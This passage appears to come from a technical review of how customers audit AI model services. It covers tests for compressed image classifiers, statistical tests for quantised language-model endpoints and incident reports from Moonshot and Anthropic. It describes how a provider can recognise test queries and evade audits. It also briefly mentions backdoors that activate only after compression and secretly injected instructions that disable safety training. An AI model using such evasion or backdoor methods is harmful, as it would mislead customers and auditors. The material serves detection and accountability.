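If each sample has a 40.8% chance of exposing a pruned copy, five independent samples would expose it about 93% of the time and nine about 99%. The claim therefore roughly holds for compression, as long as the provider doesn't react to the test. It doesn't hold for light fine-tuning of the last layer, which changed the label of only 2.5% of PublicCheck's samples, so an owner would need about 120 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a difference.

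### Can the provider recognise the samples?

Wang and colleagues also tested PublicCheck against providers that try to evade detection. They assumed the provider had obtained up to 2,000 PublicCheck samples per class and part of the original training data. A network trained to separate these samples from real photographs did no better than chance. Training the compressed model on them helped it pass fewer than 2% of new samples. They suggest this is because very similar PublicCheck images can have quite different labels, so the model treats them as noise and learns no general pattern.

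Another test measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild each incoming image. It flagged more than 91% of samples with altered pixels but less than 2.3% of PublicCheck's samples. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 90% of those samples also flagged about half of ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the provider would have to give up manipulating the test.

This seems too optimistic, because a provider could tolerate a filter that mistakes half of ordinary requests for tests. Suppose the compressed copy costs a quarter as much to run as the original. If the provider sends half of its ordinary requests to each, its computing cost falls to 62.5% of the honest cost, leaving aside the cost of the filter. Only one PublicCheck sample in ten would reach the compressed copy. If each sample that reached it had a 57% chance of exposing it, a test of five samples would detect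 the copy about 25% of the time. The provider would probably pass the test while keeping half of its savings.

Hoque and colleagues built a much better filter. They assumed that the provider knows which method the owner uses but has no leaked samples. The provider runs the published method on its own copy of the model to make examples, then trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary photographs. The classifier uses the model's confidence in its top labels and the distance between the neuron values an image produces in the model and those of normal images. For PublicCheck, it also uses traces that the autoencoder leaves in the picture, such as unusual contrast at the edges of small blocks. The classifier recognised 98.1% of PublicCheck's samples and wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary images.

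With this filter in place, the chance that one PublicCheck sample would show a changed label fell from 29.4% to 0.38%, averaged over all tested alterations. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label, an owner would need about 780 PublicCheck samples but only about 42 ordinary photographs. Hoque and colleagues use a stricter standard of at least ten changed labels, which requires 4,082 PublicCheck samples or 221 photographs.

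The two groups disagree about whether a provider can recognise the samples, probably partly because they used different detectors. Wang and colleagues tried simple thresholds and classifiers applied to the image, while Hoque and colleagues combined many measurements, including some from inside the model. Hoque and colleagues also adapted the released code for PublicCheck, so their samples may be easier to recognise than those from the original set-up. An owner should still plan for the better detector, since a provider can choose which one to use.

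The filter may be less attractive to a provider that only wants to save money. Hoque and colleagues appear to take the measurements from the original model, and a provider that ran the original on every request would save nothing by compressing it. To save money, the provider would have to take the measurements from the compressed copy and run the original only on flagged requests. This would probably work, because the two models have similar internal values, but Hoque and colleagues did not report testing it.

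The provider's advantage also depends on knowing which method the owner uses. When Hoque and colleagues trained the filter only on samples from the other four methods they studied, it recognised 54.4% of PublicCheck's samples. A filter trained only on samples from MiSentry, the method that compares a collection of altered models, recognised about 25%. Against that filter, 66 PublicCheck samples were as effective as 221 ordinary photographs. However, a provider can prepare for all the published methods at once. A filter trained on all five recognised 98.7% of PublicCheck's samples, so an owner relying on secrecy would need an unpublished method.

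### Making a test look like ordinary traffic

Let $S$ be the chance that a test input gets a different label from the altered model, and $d$ the fraction of test inputs that the provider recognises. If the two are independent, the chance that one input exposes the change is

$$(1 - d)\,S .$$

As $d$ approaches 1, this falls to zero however sensitive the input is. A test by query therefore becomes less effective as the provider gets better at telling it from ordinary traffic. If an ordinary photograph changes its label with probability $S_0$, special samples are worth using only while $d$ is below about $1 - S_0/S$. With the rates in the last table, PublicCheck loses its advantage over ordinary photographs once the provider recognises about 59% of its samples if the model was compressed by rounding, or 72% if it was compressed by pruning. In practice the threshold is a little lower, because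 filters tend to catch the most sensitive samples first.

Hoque and colleagues tried to make special samples harder to recognise. MiSentry already limits how uncertain the model may be about a sample, so that the sample resembles normal images in this respect. When they tightened the limit as far as they could in their test, a filter recognised 72.4% of the samples instead of 95.0%, but the share that changed labels also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. They then designed MAZE, a method that also keeps the internal neuron values close to normal. The filter recognised only 60.5% of its samples, partly because a quarter of them were images that MAZE had failed to modify. Those it did modify changed labels 7.19% of the time, hardly more than the 7.10% for ordinary images.

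Besides the pictures themselves, a real provider could examine the timing of requests and the history of each account, which Hoque and colleagues left out. Five photographs from an account that never sends anything else would be suspicious even if each one looked natural. An owner should therefore send test inputs through accounts that also carry normal traffic, and spread them over time.

To detect compression, the owner may not need special inputs. If customers reach the model through the owner's own app, the owner can save their requests and the provider's answers, later pick some requests at random, and compare the saved answers with the reference model's. The provider cannot filter out these tests because they are ordinary requests, and it has already answered by the time the owner chooses them. At the average rates in the table, 13 requests would give a 95% chance of exposing a rounded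 copy and 25 a pruned one. A copy compressed so carefully that it disagrees with the original on only one image in 300 would take about 900. The owner needs a machine that can run the reference model and permission to keep customers' pictures, but doesn't need to know the pictures' correct labels.

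## Language-model services that may run quantised weights

A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB if each weight has 16 bits. A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory, so a provider needs at least two to run the model. With 4-bit weights, the model shrinks to 35 GB and fits on one. A provider that sells the model by name therefore has a good reason to quantise it, and may not state the precision in its price list.

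The checks for image classifiers don't help this provider's customers much, because the replies are partly random and the customer often has no copy of the weights. Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that most of its users have to go through a provider. Checking is difficult even with a reference copy, because two servers running the same weights compute slightly different numbers.

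### Why honest servers disagree

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the customer can usually set. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and at $T = 0$ the server picks that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same reply, but on most services it sometimes gives different ones.

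The differences come from rounding, as they do with image classifiers. Rounding can make a total depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of products for every token, and changing the order can alter the last digits of its logits.

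The numbers a language model computes for the same prompt can vary between runs, mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the GPU's low-level routines divide up their sums, so other people's traffic can change the numbers behind one customer's reply. The same thing happens on servers without GPUs. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel threads, which can finish in a different order on each run, but Thinking Machines found that this explanation was mostly wrong. The company also wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, but customers depend on the provider to use them.

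Hardware and software add further differences. A large service may send two successive requests to different GPUs, and a new software version can change the order in which they all add numbers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. They also cite work from 2024 that used differences between platforms to identify the hardware and software behind a service. An auditor therefore can't expect all of these differences to average out, because some are constant offsets between one honest set-up and another.

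A small rounding difference can change a whole reply. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding decides which one ranks highest, and every later token depends on that choice. Suppose rounding changes the choice at 1% of positions. A greedy reply of 100 tokens would then match the reference with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and a reply of 500 tokens with probability 0.7%.

### Simple checks that a quantised copy can pass

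Cai and colleagues tried four fairly simple ways of detecting a quantised copy. In the first, they trained a text classifier to tell the replies of a full-precision model from those of its quantised version. Its accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.65%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that this type of classifier also needs far too many requests to be practical.

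The two sets of replies may still differ despite the poor result, because the classifier judged one reply at a time and a very small difference can show up across many replies. The best figure, 51.65%, is more likely luck than a real advantage, since some of the other figures are below 50%. If the advantage were real, an auditor would need about 8,300 replies for it to reach three standard deviations above 50%.

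The second check compared scores on standard benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The scores of the original and quantised models overlapped, as expected, because the score of a model that answers 80% of questions correctly will vary by about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 questions by chance alone, and quantisation often lowers accuracy by less than that. Gao and colleagues add that short questions poorly represent many customers' uses of a model, such as writing code or summarising long documents.

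When Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries using greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, the services' replies never matched those of their local copies. If greedy decoding worked perfectly, one mismatch would prove a change, as with an image classifier. Here, an auditor who treated every mismatch as evidence of quantisation would have accused all of the services. The result fits the arithmetic above, at least for long replies.

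Their last check used log probabilities, which can reveal changes too small to alter the text. But the values varied between honest set-ups, so an exact comparison failed here too.

In the first version of their study, from April 2025, Cai and colleagues judged log probabilities to be a stronger check than text where a service offers them. In the revised version, presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they concluded that nondeterminism defeats log-probability methods on real services. They called software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommended attested hardware instead.

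That conclusion is right about exact comparisons but less convincing for software tests in general, because a test can measure the fluctuation too. An auditor can collect many outputs from each side and test whether they could have come from the same distribution.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues developed a test of this kind that needs only text. The auditor chooses prompts, sends each one several times to the service and to the reference model, and compares the two sets of replies. The reference can be a local copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

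The comparison uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts with a function $k(y, y')$ that gives the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. Statisticians call such a function a kernel. If $P$ is the reference model's distribution of replies and $Q$ the service's, then

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim P}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')] .$$

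The first term is the average similarity between two replies from the reference, the second is the average between two replies from the service, and the last is the average between one reply from each. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. The MMD is positive if replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do.

The choice of kernel matters a great deal. The simplest one gives 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others. With enough data it would detect any difference, but long replies are hardly ever identical, so in a small sample every value may be 0. Another option counts all the strings of tokens that two replies share, which is slow. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token:

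$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\} .$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They named this the Hamming kernel after a standard way of counting differences between strings.

For example, if each word is a token, the reference model might answer a prompt with "the bank was founded" and "the bank was established", which agree at three positions. The service might answer the same prompt with "the bank is based" and "the bank is located", which also agree at three. Each reference reply agrees with each service reply only at the two positions of "the bank", so the estimated MMD is $3 + 3 - 2 \times 2 = 2$.

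The auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether the observed maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large. If the two sources are the same, swapping the labels "reference" and "service" between replies should make no systematic difference. The auditor pools the replies, divides them into two groups at random, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the original. An auditor who reports a change only when the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

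The four replies above can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The actual division gives 2 and the other two give −1, so the p-value is 1/3, which is too high to show a difference. Ten replies from each side can be divided in 92,378 ways, so a real difference can produce a much smaller p-value.

The Hamming kernel can miss some differences between models because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "yes, always" or "no, never" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, never" or "no, always" with equal probability, the token frequencies are the same and the MMD is 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish all distributions, but quantisation is unlikely to change a model's outputs while leaving all these frequencies the same.

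### What the test found

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts at a time, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. They sampled up to 50 tokens per reply at a temperature of 1. With an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 requests, the median power was 77.4% across five models and several kinds of change. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and a watermark, a statistical pattern added to text so that the provider can recognise it later. The test had much less power when the only change was storing weights with 16 bits instead of 32.

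The test could also detect fine-tuning. After 42 training steps on computer code, it detected a change in replies to the Wikipedia prompts more than half the time. Swapping in a different model was even easier to detect, with a power of 100% for most pairs. The exceptions were pairs of Llama models. When the replies came from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Llama-3.1-70B, the power was 75%, although the smaller model has about a ninth as many weights. That comparison required matching replies letter by letter instead of token by token, which makes the test less sensitive.

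In the summer of 2024, researchers used the test to audit 31 endpoints at which nine providers served four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Replies from eleven endpoints differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two of the 31 endpoints would fail by chance even if all of them served the released weights, so chance can't account for most of the eleven failures.

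The test doesn't show why an endpoint failed. The provider may have quantised the weights, added a watermark or made a mistake in the sampling settings. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Careful quantisation normally changes a model far less than that, so a mistake in the set-up seems more likely in those cases.

Cai and colleagues found that a provider can easily weaken the test by sending only some requests to a substitute model. When the substitute answered only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to chance, because the MMD shrinks with the square of that fraction, here to 4% of its full size. The auditor could send more requests, but the test already sends every prompt about ten times, and a provider might notice the repetition or return stored replies.

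### Ranking one reply among many

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The auditor generates many replies to the same prompt on a local reference copy, then checks where the service's reply falls among them. The test orders the replies by average log-rank, which Zhu and colleagues chose after trying five candidate measures.

For each token in a reply, the reference model lists its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the token's rank is its position in that list. If the three tokens of a short reply have ranks 1, 1 and 4, the score is $(\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 4)/3 = 0.46$. A low score means that the reply mostly used tokens the reference model ranked as highly probable. The auditor can compute the score from the reply's text and the reference model, so the service doesn't have to return probabilities.

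Let $s$ be the score of the service's reply and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ the scores of the $m$ reference replies. Its relative position among them is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s > s_j\} + U \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s = s_j\}\right),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose that ten reference replies score 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.75, and the service's reply scores 0.46. Six reference replies score lower and one ties. If $U$ happens to be 0.3, then $r = (6 + 0.3)/10 = 0.63$.

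If the service runs the reference model, its reply is an eleventh draw from the same distribution as the other ten, so it is equally likely to take any position from lowest to highest. Over many prompts, the values of $r$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompts are. A quantised copy might choose unlikely tokens slightly more often, which would push the values towards 1. A copy that chose common tokens more often would push them towards 0.

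Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises test, which dates from 1928. It sorts the $n$ values and compares each with the place where it would lie if they were perfectly spread out:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n} .$$

For four prompts, the ideal positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.12, 0.40, 0.63 and 0.85 lie close to them and give $\omega^2 = 0.02$. Values of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 are bunched near the top and give 0.36. For large samples, $\omega^2$ exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time if the service is honest, so these four bunched values aren't enough to accuse a service. If 100 prompts gave the same pattern, $\omega^2$ would be about 9 and the evidence would be overwhelming.

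Evenly spread ranks don't prove that the models are identical, since two different replies can have the same score. A provider could in theory change which replies the model gives while keeping the distribution of scores the same.

### Four bits and eight bits

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and limited replies to 30 tokens. Their test sent each of 100 prompts to the service once and used 100 reference replies per prompt, so the auditor pays for 100 replies and generates 10,000 locally. For comparison, they gave the MMD test the same number of paid replies by sending ten prompts ten times each.

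They varied the fraction of requests answered by the quantised copy from none to all and averaged the statistical power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, while one that can't detect the copy should score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Quantised copy | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2-9b, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
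| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The largest improvement was on the 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9b, a Google model with 9 billion weights. The average of 0.392 includes cases in which the copy answered only a few requests, so the test does better against a provider that uses the copy for every request. On the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.049, the same as it would if the provider had changed nothing. A customer limited to 100 requests has practically no chance of catching a provider that uses 8-bit copies with this test.

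The type of prompt also made a large difference. On programming questions, the rank test's score for the 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 to 0.136, and the MMD test scored slightly higher, at 0.170. On mathematics problems, the rank test scored 0.297. An auditor may therefore gain as much by choosing suitable prompts as by choosing the better test.

Some other changes were much easier to detect. When the provider secretly added an instruction meant to disable the model's safety training, the rank test scored at least 0.858 for every instruction tried. It also detected fine-tuning after one pass through 500 examples. In a separate experiment, it was good at detecting a changed sampling temperature. Such a change can mislead an auditor looking for quantisation.

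Zhu and colleagues then tested real providers against a reference copy on one of their own GPUs, running each test 500 times and recording how often it detected a difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rank test did so 96% of the time at Nebius and 99% at Novita, and the MMD test gave similar figures. For Gemma-2-9b at Nebius, the rank test detected a difference 31% of the time and the MMD test 43%. Zhu and colleagues count only figures above 50% as a significant deviation, but 31% is about six times the rate expected from an identical model, so something about Nebius's deployment probably differed from the reference, though the difference may have been harmless.

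Changing only the GPU can raise the number of false alarms. When the same Llama weights ran on a second type of GPU, the rank test reported a difference 9.4% of the time and the MMD test 14.2%, although the nominal rate is 5%. An auditor who plans to accuse a provider in public should first measure the false-alarm rate on several set-ups known to run the unmodified weights, and demand stronger evidence to allow for it.

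A missing space caused a much worse false alarm for Mistral-7B served by Hugging Face. The MMD test reported a difference every time, while the rank test did so only 18.8% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test reported a difference only 21.1% of the time.

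The rank test works only for models with public weights, because the auditor must run the reference model and see its probabilities. It is harder for a provider to recognise than the MMD test because it uses ordinary prompts and single requests. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method and routes prompts to the original model when they are likely to produce unusual scores.

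### Watching the first token

A customer without a reference copy can still ask whether a service has changed since last week. Chauvin and colleagues built a very cheap test for this out of log probabilities. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Depending on the provider, the service returns between five and 20 of them. The auditor repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the average change:

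$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right| ,$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.12, then $S = (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07$. A permutation test shows whether that is more than the usual fluctuation. If a token drops off the list in one reply, the auditor fills in the lowest value on that list.

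The evaluation used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise to the weights. Each test was rated by how often it gave a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. The log-probability test achieved 91.5%, repeated algebra questions from a benchmark 87.8%, and the MMD test 67.0%. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the MMD test. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

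This does not necessarily contradict the revised conclusion of Cai and colleagues, because the two groups use log probabilities for different comparisons. Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its own past, so a constant offset due to its hardware cancels out. An auditor who compares the service with a local copy on another GPU may not be able to distinguish that offset from the effect of mild quantisation.

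The main obstacle is that many services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models there, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from a group with the same lead researcher, presents a method that does without them. The method uses prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest logit, which the paper calls border inputs. They resemble test pictures placed on the boundary between two labels, but lowering the temperature makes them much more sensitive to a change in the weights. While the tie is exact, each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature above 0. If a change to the weights raises one logit by 0.01,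 the formula for $P(i)$ gives that token a probability of 50.25% at a temperature of 1, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability becomes 99.995%.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They study the ratio between the effect of a small weight change on the output and the output's random variation. As the temperature approaches 0, this ratio grows without limit for almost any direction of change if two or more tokens are tied for most likely, but falls to 0 if one token is ahead. At low temperature, border inputs are therefore extremely sensitive to small weight changes, while a randomly chosen prompt is nearly useless for detecting them.

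To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. Exact ties ought to be very rare, but limited precision makes some logits equal, and because of nondeterminism the token chosen from a tie can vary between runs. The method therefore depends on the same rounding noise that interferes with other tests. If a server always gave the same greedy answer to a prompt, the auditor would find no border inputs but could compare greedy answers directly.

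Later, the auditor sends the same prompts again and checks whether both answers still appear. One prompt isn't enough, because two equally likely tokens give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five prompts, this happens on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts with three requests each and average the differences. On altered models like those in the earlier study, this scored 90% and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that needs only text scored 88% and cost $67.

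Border inputs were found on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints tested. An earlier set of 53 endpoints, checked daily for 23 days, showed eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public change log of the provider, Together AI, which had redirected requests for one model to a different one. The other seven may have had many causes.

Neither study tested quantised copies. Rounding every weight is much like adding a little random noise, so these tests would probably detect a provider switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights during the audit, but they would not detect one that had used 8-bit weights from the start. Border inputs also can't easily serve as a fingerprint of the published model, because they overlap only moderately between providers that serve the same weights.

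The customer needs a reference from somewhere else to answer that question. They could collect it from an endpoint they trust more, such as the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models from ten families and also estimates what fraction of requests a substitute answers. However, it concentrates on swaps between different models, which are easier to detect than a change of precision.

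### Is unannounced quantisation a breach?

Suppose a provider advertises Llama-3.1-70B without stating the precision, and serves it with 8-bit weights. Whether the provider has broken a promise depends on whether the name "Llama-3.1-70B" includes quantised versions of the model.

Cai and colleagues argue that the advertised model name amounts to an implicit contract with the customer. Gao and colleagues likewise note that customers assume a provider's version is equivalent to the original. If researchers evaluate a model through a provider without knowing it is quantised, they may publish a score that is too low, and others may be unable to repeat their experiments. Quantisation can also be a safety risk, because someone can build a model whose backdoor appears only after compression, and a customer who tested only the published weights would miss it.

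A provider could argue that a model's name specifies a set of trained weights but not the arithmetic used to run them. Every server rounds, honest servers already give different answers, and few customers would call it fraud to store 32-bit weights in 16 bits. If customers can't tell an 8-bit copy from the original and pay less for it, they seem to have lost nothing. Some providers certainly act as though they needn't explain such choices to customers. In 2025 the log-probability test flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

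The provider's argument is reasonable for careful 8-bit quantisation, which even the best text tests often missed. It is much weaker for 4-bit copies, which the same tests could detect in 100 short replies. Even at 8 bits, finding no difference in 100 replies of 30 tokens doesn't show that a customer who sends a million long documents will find none. A customer who tested the service before choosing it also has a fair complaint if the provider lowers the precision afterwards.

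Providers could settle most of these disputes by stating the precision of the models they run. This would also make audits more meaningful, because an audit tests whether the provider is running the advertised model, and without a stated precision the auditor has to guess which version to use as the reference. Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose every systematic change that affects outputs, including changes of hardware. That may be more than most customers need, but a provider could list the number of bits in one extra column of its price list. To determine the precision from outside, a customer needs hundreds of requests and a machine that can run the model, and at 8 bits the test may still not work.

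## Faults and silent updates that look like tampering

An integrity check can show that a service's answers differ from the reference, but not why. The provider may have swapped in a cheaper model, set up the right one incorrectly, or installed an update it was entitled to install. AI companies have published detailed accounts of their own mistakes and updates, several of which would have looked much like fraud to outsiders.

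### Hosts that ran the right weights badly

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 language models, so anyone with enough hardware can host them. It also sells access through its own service. In September 2025 it released the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test that compares other hosts with that service. K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

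The verifier mainly checks tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes to have other software do something, such as search the web. It has to name an available tool and give the details in a fixed format. Even a small error rate matters, because a model may make dozens of calls in one task. If 2% of calls fail, a task with 50 calls has a 36% chance of finishing without a failure.

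The test sends a host 4,000 requests and counts how many replies end as ordinary text, how many end in a tool call, how many calls break the format and how many succeed. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a similarity score based on the Euclidean distance between the host's counts $h_j$ and the official ones $o_j$. The published figures fit the formula

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{4000}\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j - o_j)^2} .$$

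For example, compared with its standard service, Moonshot's Turbo service ended 20 fewer replies as text, made 15 more tool calls, all successful, and ended five more replies in some other way. The distance is $\sqrt{20^2 + 15^2 + 15^2 + 5^2} = 29.6$, where 15 appears twice because the test counts both calls made and calls that succeeded. This gives a similarity of 99.26%, which matches the published score.

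| Host | Similarity to the official service (%) |
|---|---|
| Moonshot Turbo | 99.26 |
| NovitaAI | 92.87 |
| Groq | 89.39 |
| Fireworks | 88.83 |
| Nebius | 70.49 |
| Chutes | 49.12 |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93 |

Moonshot's own published weights can produce scores similar to those of the lowest-scoring hosts, though a customer who saw only the scores might well suspect those hosts of serving a different model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the published K2 weights on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on the official service. By the formula above, this set-up would have scored about 55%, even though a hash of its weights would have matched.

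The faults were in the software around the model. Before a language model can answer, the server uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one long text, which should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template listed explicitly, and the setting that adds this marker was not among them. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool. Another fault turned empty messages from earlier in the conversation into stray fragments of code. The program that reads tool calls also required labels such as "functions.search:2" and discarded valid calls labelled "search:2".

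After Moonshot corrected the template, about 1,000 calls succeeded (vLLM reports both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining gap came from calls that failed the format check, some of them because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a program called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the offered tools. The published weights don't include that program, so a host could run them correctly and still have fewer successful calls than the official service.

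The text comparisons described in the previous section would probably have detected the missing marker on almost any chat prompt, but they would have caught the labelling fault only if the prompts involved tools. To find the cause, the engineer built the complete prompt by hand and sent it to a lower-level endpoint where vLLM does not apply the template. Most of the failures disappeared, which suggested that the template was at fault rather than the weights. A customer can run the same test at any host that offers both kinds of endpoint. If the difference remains with a hand-built prompt and the same sampling settings, quantisation or a different model becomes a more likely explanation.

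Sampling settings caused many false suspicions too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later Kimi K2.6, says misused settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot then set fixed values for the temperature and a related setting on its own service for models that reason before answering. It still found widespread differences between hosts, so it extended the verifier to six checks. One is a mathematics test with very long answers, meant to expose quantisation and memory faults that short tests miss. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which few ordinary customers could afford to repeat often.

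The same model can get very different mathematics scores on different hosts. Willison reports a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, of 11 hosts serving the open model gpt-oss-120b. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, four scored between 80% and 90%, and one scored 36.7%. Because six hosts agree, an auditor has a reasonable idea of what the model should score and an obvious reason to question the lowest-scoring host. The score alone does not show whether that host's weights, settings or software were responsible.

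Groq told customers in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* that it had improved its detection of failed calls, so that a failure would produce an error message and the customer could try again. It was also working on a restriction similar to Moonshot's Enforcer. In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI warns other hosts that an overloaded server can report success when it has failed, which then looks like a fault in the model.

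Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with the hosts it ranks, and it used the results to promote its own service. However, it published the test's code, so a host that disputes its score can repeat the measurement.

### Bugs at Anthropic that resembled substitution

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began complaining that the answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs. The following spring, Anthropic investigated similar complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further causes.

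| Cause | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Most probable token sometimes dropped | Late August to 4 September 2025; 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
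| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions left idle for more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code |

The first bug would have looked just like partial substitution. Anthropic's system mistakenly sent a small share of ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer inputs. An auditor who sent 100 independent requests while the share was 0.8% had a 55% chance of reaching at least one of these servers. A comparison based on the MMD would have had almost no chance of detecting the difference, because at that share the MMD is only 0.0064% of what it would be if every request went to these servers.

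The requests weren't independent either, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. One user could therefore get a whole conversation of poor answers while another saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

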